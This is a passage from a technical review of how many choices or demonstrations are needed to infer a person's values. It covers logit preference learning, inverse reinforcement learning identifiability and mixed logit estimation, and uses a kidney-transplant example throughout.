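Ge and colleagues also prove that the number of answers needed to predict a person's choices can grow exponentially in 1/ε under any noise curve that is continuous at zero, including the logit and normal curves.

The proof relies on a questionnaire that repeats one near-tied question. In the kidney example, the person values one dependent at five years. If every question offers one dependent against five years and 15 days, the options differ in value by 0.004, and the person picks the extra years 50.1% of the time. It would take about 680,000 independent answers for the majority to match their true preference with 95% confidence. If the offer were ten years instead, the person would pick the extra years 62% of the time, and about 43 answers would be enough.

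The questionnaire contains only one question, so a researcher who gets it wrong has a prediction error of 100%. The required number of answers grows without limit as the options get closer to a tie. But the regret from the mistake is only the value of 15 days.

The problem mostly disappears when near-ties are rare. Ge and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed grows only polynomially if the options are spread out enough and the noise drops quickly as options become less evenly matched.

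*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) separates close pairs from clear ones more directly. To get a lower bound on the share of pairs that a fitted model orders correctly, it takes the share whose true values differ by k or more and subtracts a term that depends on the estimation error and shrinks as k grows. For example, if the typical error in a value difference is 0.2, at most 4% of pairs can have an error of 1 or more. If 90% of pairs truly differ by at least 1, the model then orders at least 86% of all pairs correctly. The estimation error depends on the number of answers, the complexity of the model and how well the comparisons connect the options.

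### What consistency changes

Newer results show that, with ordinary questionnaires, consistent people are easier to learn about than the guarantee by Zhu and colleagues suggests. That guarantee makes them look hard to learn about because it gets exponentially worse as weights grow. The newer results also show that it does not separate the tradeoff ratios from the scale.

Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, study normally distributed features. Let B be the length of the weight vector when the features have variance one and the noise has its standard size, so that a larger B means a more consistent person. They show that a finite estimate exists with high probability once n exceeds a constant times B(m + log(1/δ)), and that this many choices are necessary, apart from the constant. An earlier guarantee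 required a number of choices proportional to B⁸. Their February 2026 revision shows that nearly the same result holds for many other spread-out feature distributions, and for people who don't follow the logit model exactly, though such people may require more choices.

They then bound the error in the direction of the weights separately from the error in their length. The direction fixes all the tradeoff ratios, while the length is the scale. The two errors are of the order

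direction: √((m + log(1/δ))/(Bn))

length: √(B³(m + log(1/δ))/n)

If one person is four times as consistent as another and both answer the same number of questions, the bound on the direction error is half as large for the more consistent person. The bound on the length error is eight times as large in absolute terms and twice as large relative to the true length. So a more consistent person's tradeoffs are easier to learn, but their exact level of consistency is harder to learn.

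Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, look at the direction alone. They also assume normally distributed features, and write β for the measure of consistency. To get the direction within a distance ε of the truth, the number of answers needed is of the order:

- m/(β²ε²) when β is below about 1
- m/(βε²) when β is between about 1 and 1/ε
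- m/ε when β is above about 1/ε

They prove that no method can do better, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The table uses these formulas with ε = 0.1, an angle of about six degrees between the true and estimated weights. The middle column shows the average share of answers that agree with the person's own weights.

| Consistency β | Answers that agree with the weights | Answers needed, compared with β = 1 |
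| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60% | 4 times as many |
| 1 | 67% | the same |
| 5 | 89% | a fifth |
| 20 | 97% | a tenth |

These results depend on having enough questions in which the person values the options about equally. Yes-or-no features can break this condition. Suppose each feature favors either A or B by one unit, and a person puts a weight of 5 on a single feature and ignores the rest. Every value difference is 5 or −5, so the person gives the preferred answer 99.3% of the time and the researcher learns little about the exact weight. Another person, whose weight vector has the same length, might put 2.5 on each of four features, and three in eight questions would then be exact ties. Chardon and colleagues show that the behavior of maximum likelihood depends heavily on the direction of the weights with yes-or-no features, but not with normally distributed ones.

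### Choosing the questions

The results above assume that questions are chosen at random. If the person answers without noise, a researcher who can design each question based on earlier answers needs far fewer. Ge and colleagues prove that about m log(√m/ε) such questions are enough to bring the weight error below ε.

The method is the bisection from the first section, extended to several weights. Suppose there are five nonnegative weights that sum to one, and each feature runs from 0 to 1. To test whether the first weight is above 0.5, the researcher offers a choice between patient A, who is better by 0.5 on the first feature, and patient B, who is better by 0.5 on each of the other four. The person picks A only if the first weight exceeds the other four combined, which means it is above 0.5. If they pick B, the next question tests whether the first weight is above 0.25 by making A better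 by 0.75 on the first feature and B better by 0.25 on each of the others.

The algorithm makes cuts like these along perpendicular directions instead of one weight at a time:

1. Since the five weights sum to one, they can vary in only four independent directions. The set of possible weights is at most 1.41 long in any direction.
2. The researcher picks a direction and asks a question whose boundary cuts the remaining set in the middle. The answer rules out one half.
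3. Five such questions reduce the length in that direction to 0.044 or less.
4. After doing this for all four directions, the researcher has asked 20 questions and confined the weights to a four-dimensional box with sides shorter than 0.05.
5. The center of the box is the estimate. It is at most 0.05 from any corner, so the weight error is at most 0.05.

Reducing the permitted error to 0.025 takes one more question per direction, or 24 in all. With random questions, halving the error in a noise-free person's weights takes about twice as many answers, because the researcher could already predict the answers to most new questions.

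The method calls for a pair of options with exactly the right feature differences, but such a pair may describe an unrealistic patient. Small deviations are acceptable. Ge and colleagues allow the cut to miss the middle by up to a tenth of the remaining length, so each answer still removes at least 40% of it. In the example, that raises the total from 20 questions to at most 28.

Noise is a much bigger problem. A single wrong answer makes the algorithm permanently discard the half that contains the true weights. Even if the person gave the preferred answer 90% of the time, the chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake would be 12%. At 62%, it would be about 1 in 13,000. The algorithm also tends to ask about near-ties, since a question that splits the remaining weights evenly is often one on which the person is nearly indifferent.

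Ge and colleagues therefore repeat each question and follow the majority. If the answers split almost evenly, the algorithm treats the true weights as close to that cut and moves on to the next direction. If each answer has a 62% chance of being right, it takes about 120 repetitions per question to be 95% confident that all 20 majorities are right, or about 2,500 answers in total. This assumes that the repetitions are independent, but a real person would remember the question.

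The repetitions also remove most of the advantage of bisection as the target gets more precise. Near a tie, the chance of the preferred answer exceeds one half by only about a quarter of the value difference, and the number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of that excess. Halving ε therefore quadruples the repetitions. Ge and colleagues conclude that their method still needs far fewer answers than random questions, but their comparison omits this square. With it included, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² for both methods. Methods that update a probability for every possible set of weights, instead of ruling out half of them, don't need these repetitions.

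Adaptive questions have a clearer advantage when options have no shared features. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (2026) studies a logit model in which each of N options has its own value. For a fixed accuracy, adaptive questions need about N log N answers, while questions fixed in advance need at least about N² log N. One explanation is that we learn most from comparing options that are close in value. An adaptive researcher can first sort the options and then compare neighbors, but one who fixes the questions in advance doesn't know which options will be neighbors and has to cover nearly all the pairs.

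Five yes-or-no features can describe 32 different patients. If each patient had a separate value, N would be 32, so N log N would be 160 and N² log N would be 5,120, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out constants. Assuming that a patient's value is a weighted sum of features replaces the 32 unknown values with five weights, but this only helps if the assumption is roughly true of the person making the choices.

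Asking for rankings is another way to get more information from each question. Ranking four patients implies an answer for all six pairs, though these answers aren't independent. Zhu and colleagues show that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking at once gives more precise weights than splitting it into pairs. They also cite a recommendation that people rank no more than seven options at a time.

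### The best precision to expect

Most of these results leave out constants, so we can't use them to predict how precise an estimate from 13 or 60 answers will be. A simpler calculation gives a lower bound on the estimate's error. It uses Fisher information, which measures how much information an answer provides about a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues describe how survey designers use it to calculate a questionnaire's expected standard errors before anyone answers it.

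Suppose each feature takes the value +1 when it favors A and −1 when it favors B, and the features vary independently. In the logit model, one answer provides p(1 − p) units of information about each weight, where p is the chance of choosing A. This is at most 1/4, when the person is indifferent. So n answers provide at most n/4 units, and the standard error, which is one over the square root of the information, is at least

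2/√n

The table applies this to a true weight of 0.5. If the other features balance out, a person who gives a feature that weight chooses the option it favors 62% of the time. The last two columns show the 95% interval around an estimate that equals the true weight.

| Answers | Smallest standard error | Interval for the weight | Interval for the 62% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 0.55 | −0.59 to 1.59 | 36% to 83% |
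| 60 | 0.26 | −0.01 to 1.01 | 50% to 73% |
| 600 | 0.08 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 58% to 66% |

With 13 answers, a researcher can't tell whether the feature counts for or against an option, and even with 60, the interval for its weight still just includes zero. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula because every question varies all of them at once. But the errors in the individual weights add up, so with five features and 60 answers, the distance between the true and estimated weights is typically at least 0.58.

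Real questionnaires need more answers than this. If the person gives the preferred answer 88% of the time, each answer provides 0.105 units of information instead of 0.25, so the same precision takes 2.4 times as many answers. Correlated features raise the number further. The formula is also a large-sample approximation, and with 13 answers a finite estimate may not exist.

Estimating a tradeoff ratio takes even more answers when the weights are small compared with the noise. If two features both have a true weight of 0.5, their true ratio is 1. Under the same ideal conditions, the estimate's typical error after n answers is about 5.7/√n, which is 73% after 60 answers and 23% after 600. Reducing it to 10% takes about 3,200 answers. If the person is four times as consistent, so that both weights are 2, about 200 answers are enough.

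Adaptive questioning can't reduce the error below 2/√n with features coded this way, because no question provides more than a quarter of a unit of information about a weight. To get a smaller error from the same number of answers, a researcher has to use larger feature differences, ask for more than a single choice per question, or use outside information, such as other people's answers.

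## Inferring values from sequences of actions

A questionnaire records one choice per question. A researcher can instead watch a person act over time, where each action changes what they can do next, and ask which goals would explain the whole sequence. Ng and Russell set out this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields' standard models give the same choice probabilities.

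### From rewards to actions and back

A sequential decision problem has states, the situations a person can be in, and actions available in each state. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. A reward function gives the value the person places on taking an action in a state. Researchers often model it as a weighted sum of features, just as they do for the value of a patient in a questionnaire. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step the person has to wait for it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

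Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function, given a policy or a record of someone following one. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy that collects the most reward under a given reward function.

A person who looks ahead chooses by long-run value, which researchers write as Q:

Q(state, action) = reward + γ × (average value of the next state)

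In the standard noisy model, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(Q). If nothing follows the action, Q is the reward, and with two actions the model becomes the logit choice model. A one-off dilemma is therefore a sequential problem with one step.

Suppose a transplant coordinator has one kidney and can either transplant it today into patient A, who would gain 10 years of life, or hold it until tomorrow for patient B, who would gain 20. There are three states: the coordinator is deciding, the kidney is on hold, or the case is over. Each year of life gained has a reward of 0.1, so the two transplants have rewards of 1.0 and 2.0. Holding has no immediate reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The long-run value of holding is therefore 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, which is 0.8 more than transplanting today, so the coordinator holds the kidney 69% of the time.

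### Why many reward functions fit

Other rewards would produce the same 69%. Here are three possibilities, with the choices each would lead to in other situations.

| | Values years gained | Values holding itself | Dislikes holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for A's transplant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward for holding | 0 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Reward for B's transplant | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Chance of holding | 69% | 69% | 69% |
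| Chance of holding if half of held kidneys are lost | 48% | 69% | 37% |
| Chance of picking B's transplant over A's in a direct comparison | 73% | 27% | 88% |

The coordinator in the middle column gives no weight to patient B's life and might hold the kidney because giving it to whoever came first seems unfair. The coordinator's record of holds and transplants would match that of someone who cares only about years gained, no matter how long a researcher watched.

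The three columns differ by *potential-based shaping*, which changes rewards as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential Φ can be any number in each state, except that it must be zero where the problem ends. Setting Φ to 2 when the kidney is on hold turns the first column into the second, and setting it to −1 gives the third. Shaping adds γΦ to the person's reward when they enter a state and subtracts Φ one step later. Discounted back one step, the amount subtracted is also γΦ, so the two cancel. Over a whole sequence, only the potential of the starting state remains, and it can't change which plan is best because it is the same for every plan.

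Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many rewards remain undetermined when the policy is known. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n rewards undetermined. The coordinator's problem has three rewards and one observed probability, so two rewards are undetermined.

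A researcher who mistook the coordinator's decision for a one-off dilemma would get the result in the middle column. Rawat and Rust point out that any noisy policy can be explained this way, as if the person never looked ahead, because setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability fits the policy perfectly. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that people are this short-sighted.

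If the person never makes mistakes, even a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that further observation can never rule out this explanation, so they require a method to recover the reward only when the true reward is not constant. The zero reward is ruled out here under the noisy model, because someone who cared about nothing would hold the kidney half the time.

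### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to the reward would go undetected even with unlimited data of each kind. The table gives the main results for a single environment. All of these kinds of data also leave the reward for impossible events unknown.

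| Data | Changes to the reward that go unnoticed |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations without mistakes | Anything that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations with logit noise | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of sequences | None |
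| Noise-free comparisons of any parts of sequences | At least a change of scale |

People with different moral attitudes can act identically if each action gives them the same average reward. Suppose half of all held kidneys are lost. One coordinator is pleased by each survival and equally upset by each loss, while another is indifferent to both. Holding a kidney has an average reward of zero for both coordinators, so they make the same choices. Asking them to compare a sequence in which a kidney survives with one in which it is lost would tell them apart.

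Comparisons of parts are the most informative data in the table because they isolate a single event from its sequence. For example, a direct comparison of the two transplants distinguishes the three coordinators, who pick B's transplant 73%, 27% and 88% of the time. A few questions of this kind reveal more about a person's tradeoffs than any amount of observation.

The result has two limitations. Skalse and colleagues include comparisons between a single step and nothing happening at all, which people may find hard to judge. They also stress that the conclusion depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, a weakness shared by lopsided questions in one-off dilemmas.

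The researcher can ignore this ambiguity when only predicting noisy behavior in the same environment, where all three columns agree, but not when the environment changes. If half of held kidneys were lost, the predictions would range from 37% to 69%. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this problem for rewards that may depend on the next state. If an action's consequences change, a reward function learned from behavior in the old environment can assign that action any average reward in the new one.

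### Watching the same person in several environments

A change of environment can also resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the researcher observes the coordinator both when every held kidney survives and when half are lost. Call the rewards for the two transplants a and b, and the reward for holding h. The coordinator holds the kidney 69% of the time in one environment and 48% in the other, which correspond to value differences of 0.8 and −0.1:

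h + 0.90b − a = 0.8

h + 0.45b − a = −0.1

Subtracting gives 0.45b = 0.9, so b = 2.0, and only the first column of the table remains. But a and h still can't be determined separately, because adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The environments differ only in what happens after a hold, so the researcher can't learn from them how good it is to be facing the decision. If holding sometimes led back to the same decision, the researcher could learn that too.

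Cao and colleagues show more generally that observing behavior under the same reward function in two environments determines that function up to a constant, which never affects behavior, if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough. Observing behavior under two different discount factors can also determine the function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three observed agents, and also covers agents who share one environment and differ only in how they discount.

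Using discount factors is awkward for moral choices because the researcher has to know both factors in advance, and how much a person discounts a life saved later is itself one of the values the researcher is trying to infer.

A deadline can help instead. On the last step before it, the person has no future to plan for, so their choice reveals how they compare the immediate rewards. On earlier steps, their choice depends on the same rewards plus the value of what could still happen. Cao and colleagues prove that comparing the last step with earlier ones can determine the reward up to a constant within one environment. They assume that the reward does not change over time and that the researcher knows what the final state is worth to the person. They also assume that the person can reach every state and that the possible action sequences divide time between the states in sufficiently varied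 ways. The researcher needs to see many runs up to the deadline because the policy differs at each step.

Amin and Singh study a researcher who can design the environments. They assume a person who makes no mistakes and whose reward depends only on the state, and they show that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the desired precision. For example, if the researcher already knows which states the person likes most and least, each environment can let the person choose, in every other state, between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. On a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, the person stays if the current state's reward is above p. Each new environment can use a different p for each state, which halves the remaining range for every state at once. Five environments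 narrow every reward to a band about 0.03 wide.

Researchers can use hypothetical scenarios to describe environments they can't put a person in. The environments have to differ greatly because, as Cao and colleagues note, when two are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. In the coordinator's case, estimating b with a typical error of 25% takes about 170 independent choices per environment if half of held kidneys are lost in one of the environments, and about 460,000 if only 1% are lost.

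### Demonstrations and samples of the environment

Bounds on the amount of data needed for inverse reinforcement learning count different things. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Metelli and colleagues count draws from a generative model, a simulator in which the researcher can pick any state and action and see what happens next. They do not try to pick out one reward function. Their target is the set of all rewards compatible with the behavior. With S states, A actions, H steps, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, any method needs at least a number of draws of the order

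(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

Sampling every state and action equally often provably matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. For three states, two actions, two steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 29,000 draws, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the first factor by eight.

A person would never have to supply that many choices in a moral scenario, because the researcher who wrote the scenario already knows its transition probabilities. The number of demonstrations is more relevant. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They show that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, or complete runs of states and actions. This is the same rate as with noisy answers to pairwise questions. Their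 measure of error discounts errors in combinations of weights about which the behavior carries little information. If actions have predictable consequences and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

One person's actions may form a single long record, in which each situation depends on the last, rather than a set of separate runs. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for a method that works on such records. The method first estimates the policy, then reconstructs a reward function from it.

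Choosing which environments to observe someone in can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a researcher who picks each environment from a fixed set according to how much information it would add. They prove that, after an initial round of sampling, the worst regret across the set falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of trajectories. Regret falls faster than the error in the estimated weights because, near the true weights, it grows with the square of that error. In an environment outside the set, some regret may remain however many demonstrations the researcher collects, because a value that matters there may never affect behavior in the environments observed.

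One experiment used simulated agents in 100 random mazes, each with 49 positions and three goals. Actively choosing the next maze reached the same regret after 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did after 100. In some of the most useful mazes, the agent couldn't reach any goal and wandered at random, which showed that it was indifferent between all the positions that weren't goals. Active choice made no difference in a separate test where every environment gave the same information.

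These simulated agents followed the assumed noise model exactly, and the method was given their noise level, so we can't assume the figure of 20 applies to people. The largest practical application that Rawat and Rust found is a Google Maps model of route preferences, which uses 110 million trips by many travelers.

### Values and errors

The discussion so far assumes that the researcher knows how the person turns values into actions, apart from random noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever process turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning ability, habits and biases. The researcher sees only the resulting policy.

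Suppose the coordinator always holds the kidney for patient B. At least four explanations fit:

- The coordinator values years of life and plans well.
- The coordinator values nothing and holds kidneys out of habit.
- The coordinator values the act of holding and never looks ahead.
- The coordinator wants patients to lose years of life, but plans so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want.

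Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because a planner can account for the behavior there as well. Whatever policy someone follows on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some compatible reward function.

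Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy.
2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a pair with no real content, such as a planner that always follows this policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere.
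3. The empty pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude it.

A program can put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner without changing the behavior. This adds little complexity, so researchers can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

These steps hold for programming languages in which the operations involved are short. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, but that would build the answer into the choice of language.

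Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. An accurate account of a person's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about which choices are irrational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgments can change after an argument. These points suggest a long description but don't prove that one is needed. The result about opposite values doesn't depend on the conjecture.

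The argument also applies to one-off dilemmas, since an answer can be a mistake. The logit model avoids the problem by assuming that people pick the option they value more at least half the time. This rules out the coordinator who always does the opposite of what they want. Few people would object to the assumption, but no set of choices could have established it.

### Adding assumptions about rationality

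Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's values every day and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior, and they think a method could use a few such assumptions and learn the rest from data. Researchers could ask the person which of their choices were mistakes, but the answers can depend on something as minor as the order of the questions.

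The most common assumption is that people are rational apart from random noise. It fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Other work that Armstrong and Mindermann review infers the person's values together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay matters more when it is close than when it is far away. This handles only biases the researcher thought to include. A more flexible method starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjusts it to fit the person's behavior.

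One could also treat apparent biases as the best use of limited thinking power. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can do this in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

Economists tend instead to assume some of the unknowns. Rawat and Rust describe models that assume the reward for one action is known in every state, which is enough to determine the other rewards if the researcher also knows the discount factor and the person's beliefs. A study of people reading serialized fiction, for example, set the reward for quitting to zero. Researchers can also infer beliefs from choices if they know the person's values. One study assumed that professional tennis players want to win each game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

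### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Rawat and Rust warn that if the reward assigned to the fixed action is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behavior perfectly while giving the wrong rewards and wrong predictions for a changed environment.

Mistaken beliefs can have a large effect on the inferred values. Suppose the coordinator values years gained but believes that half of held kidneys are lost, when none are. They hold the kidney only 48% of the time. A researcher who assumes that the coordinator's beliefs are correct, and who rightly sets the reward at 1.0 for A's transplant and zero for holding, will infer a reward of 1.0 for B's transplant instead of the true 2.0. The coordinator then appears to value gaining 10 years and gaining 20 equally, and more observations only make the wrong estimate more precise.

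A small error in the assumed discount factor causes larger errors in the inferred rewards for more distant outcomes. If the true factor is 0.9 and the researcher assumes 0.95, the inferred reward is 5% too low for an outcome one step away and 42% too low for an outcome ten steps away.

A researcher who knows exactly how a person discounts may still be unable to plan well for them using a different discount factor. All three coordinators in the table behave identically with a factor of 0.9. With a factor of 0.5, holding the kidney is best under the rewards of the coordinator who values holding, while transplanting today is best under the rewards of the one who dislikes it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves more generally that, unless the person and the planner discount the next step by the same amount, every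 reward function has an alternative that explains the person's behavior equally well but has different best policies under the planner's discounting.

Villin and colleagues show that their regret guarantees still hold when the assumed noise level is wrong, with an added error proportional to how far the person's behavior falls short of optimal under the model. This error is therefore small for a person who nearly fits the model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees also hold when the model is wrong, but the estimate then approaches the weights that fit best within that model, which may not be the person's own. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about changed environments are the same for every reward function that fits the data, so a researcher can make them without knowing which function is true.

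## How economists estimate one person's weights from short questionnaires

Economists and market researchers rarely get hundreds of answers from one person. *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 69 health studies from 2012 that asked people to choose repeatedly between described options. In 47 of them, each person answered 9 to 16 questions, and only five studies asked more than 16.

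A short questionnaire usually yields too few choices to fit a separate model to each person. *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a guide to a statistics package on CRAN, says that separate fitting needs many choices per person, which researchers almost never have. Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008) report in *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs* that one academic study used several thousand pairs to model a single person's choices of color.

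Researchers can compensate for having few answers per person in two ways. They can get more information from each question and still estimate each person's weights separately, which Louviere and colleagues call a bottom-up approach. Or they can work top-down, by estimating how weights vary across a population and then using a person's answers to infer where that person falls within it.

### Getting more out of each question

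In a best-worst question, a person sees several options and picks the best and the worst. With four options, one more question about the remaining two completes the ranking. Louviere and colleagues consider this easier for people than ranking the options outright.

A ranking implies many choices. If someone ranks four kidney patients A, B, C, D and always follows that ranking, they would pick A from every group that includes A, which is 8 of the 15 possible groups, counting groups of one. They would pick B from the 4 groups that include B but not A, C from 2 groups, and D only when D is alone. Louviere and colleagues treat the numbers 8, 4, 2 and 1 as if they were counts of observed choices, and fit a logit model to them for each person.

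Standard errors calculated from the counts in the usual way would be too small, because the counts are not 15 independent answers. Louviere and colleagues say they want estimates that approach the right values, not statistical conclusions about a particular person.

The counts also limit how consistent anyone can appear. Consider a traveler who always picks the cheapest flight. Their first choices alone give no finite best estimate, for the reasons given earlier. When the researcher fits the counts instead, every feature other than fare gets a weight of zero. Each step down in fare doubles the odds of choosing a flight, but the doubling comes from the counting rule. The fitted model gives the cheapest of four flights a 53% chance, although this traveler would choose it every time. The method correctly shows what the traveler cares about but badly understates their consistency.

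An efficient design gets more information from the same number of questions by choosing which features vary together. Louviere and colleagues use D-optimality, which minimizes the determinant of the weights' variance-covariance matrix. This determinant summarizes the uncertainty about all the weights in a single number.

For example, a questionnaire might have 100 forced choices between patients who differ on two features. In a balanced design, the features favor the same patient in 50 questions and different patients in the other 50. If they favor the same patient in 75 questions, the correlation between them is 0.5 and the efficiency falls to √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%. The 100 unbalanced questions provide about as much information as 87 balanced ones.

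This calculation assumes that the person is nearly indifferent between the options, and the study's designs are optimal only in that case. The best questions are different for someone with strong preferences. If each feature shifts the value difference by 2 in one direction or the other, a question in which both features favor the same patient yields only 7% as much information as one in which they favor different patients.

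### What the individual models achieved

In the first test by Louviere and colleagues, 12 students each saw 16 sets of four flights described by six features, including fare, number of stops and travel time. Each student gave three answers per set, and the researchers used these 48 answers to estimate 12 weights for that student. Most students' choices seemed to depend on only two or three features.

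The researchers then used the weights to predict which flight each student had ranked first. A single set of weights for all 12 students gave the chosen flight a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 57%, compared with 25% for guessing. Separate weights for each student raised this to 64%, but this took 144 weights in total, and Louviere and colleagues conclude that the improvement was not statistically significant. They think the students agreed too much about fares, stops and travel times for individual models to help.

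In a second test, 560 people chose among either delivered pizzas or fruit juices. The individual models explained a median of 80% to 88% of the variation in each person's choice proportions, depending on the product and the number of options. The researchers calculated those proportions from the same rankings they used to fit the models, so the figures measure fit, not prediction. They also checked whether the features had any average effect on first choices that the individual models had missed, and found a significant one in only one of 53 tests. This suggests that the individual weights add up to the right pattern for the group, though errors in individual weights could still cancel out in the total.

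### The objection to adaptive questions

Louviere and colleagues don't use adaptive questioning, because the questions would then depend on the person's earlier choices, which the model is supposed to explain. This can cause a distortion called selection bias, and in 2008 the researchers knew of no proof that adaptive methods avoid it.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not favor one set of weights over another, as long as the researcher keeps every answer and the choice model is correct. The rule for picking the next question depends only on answers already in the data, so it multiplies the likelihood of every possible set of weights by the same factor. This argument fails if the researcher discards the early answers, or if the model leaves out something that affected them, such as the person still learning how the task works.

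Louviere and colleagues also object that the particular questions someone sees can change how they respond, a problem that a correct choice model would not solve. A person who happens to see many high prices may seem more sensitive to price than they would have with other questions. When everyone gets a different questionnaire, the researcher can't separate this effect from a real difference between people.

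### Locating one person in a population

*Individual-Level Parameters* (Train, 2003) describes a study of where anglers choose to fish. Some anglers like sites with campgrounds because they can stay overnight, while others dislike the crowds. The researchers estimated that the weight on campgrounds had an average of 0.116 across anglers and a standard deviation of 1.655, so about 53% liked campgrounds and 47% disliked them. The average gives almost no information about any particular angler, but that angler's own choices can show whether they probably like or dislike campgrounds.

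The model behind this estimate is called mixed logit. Each person follows a logit choice model with their own weights, and those weights come from a population distribution, such as a normal curve for each feature. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, estimate the model in two stages. They first find the averages and spreads that make everyone's answers most probable. They then apply Bayes' rule to each person:

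probability of weights w given the answers ∝ (probability of the answers given w) × (how common w is in the population)

In a small version of the kidney example, everyone gives a year of life a weight of 0.1, and equal shares of the population give a dependent a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the average weight for a dependent is 0.5. A researcher asks someone three questions that each offer a choice between five extra years and one dependent, and they choose the dependent each time.

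| Weight on a dependent | Share of population | Chance of choosing the dependent three times | Probability after the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 13% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 24% | 57% |

The average of the three weights, using the probabilities in the last column, is 0.72. This is the person's *conditional mean*, which researchers usually report as the estimate for that individual. Using the same probabilities, the chance that this person would choose one dependent over ten extra years is 43%, compared with the population figure of 38%.

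If the weights vary continuously across the population, the computer draws thousands of possible sets of weights from that distribution and averages them, giving more influence to sets that make the person's answers more likely.

Hierarchical Bayes uses the same kind of hierarchical model but starts with a probability distribution over the population's averages and spreads, then estimates the population and all the individuals together. Louviere and colleagues cite a comparison by Huber and Train in which mixed logit and hierarchical Bayes gave similar estimates for individuals. But the starting distribution can affect the estimates. Akinc and Vandebroek (2017) discuss undesirable properties of the inverse Wishart distribution, a common starting assumption for how much weights vary and correlate across people, and use simulations to test alternatives.

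### How much the person's own answers count

When a person has given few answers, their estimate stays close to the population average. This is shrinkage. If both the population distribution and the sampling error are normal, the size of the pull has a simple formula:

estimate = s × (estimate from the person's own answers) + (1 − s) × (population average)

s = (population spread)² / ((population spread)² + sampling variance)

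For example, suppose the population standard deviation of a weight is 0.5 and the sampling variance is 4/n, the square of the smallest possible standard error calculated earlier. Then s = 0.25/(0.25 + 4/n) = n/(n + 16), so the population average counts as much as 16 of the person's own answers.

| Answers | Share of the estimate from the person's own answers | Typical error, own answers only | Typical error with shrinkage |
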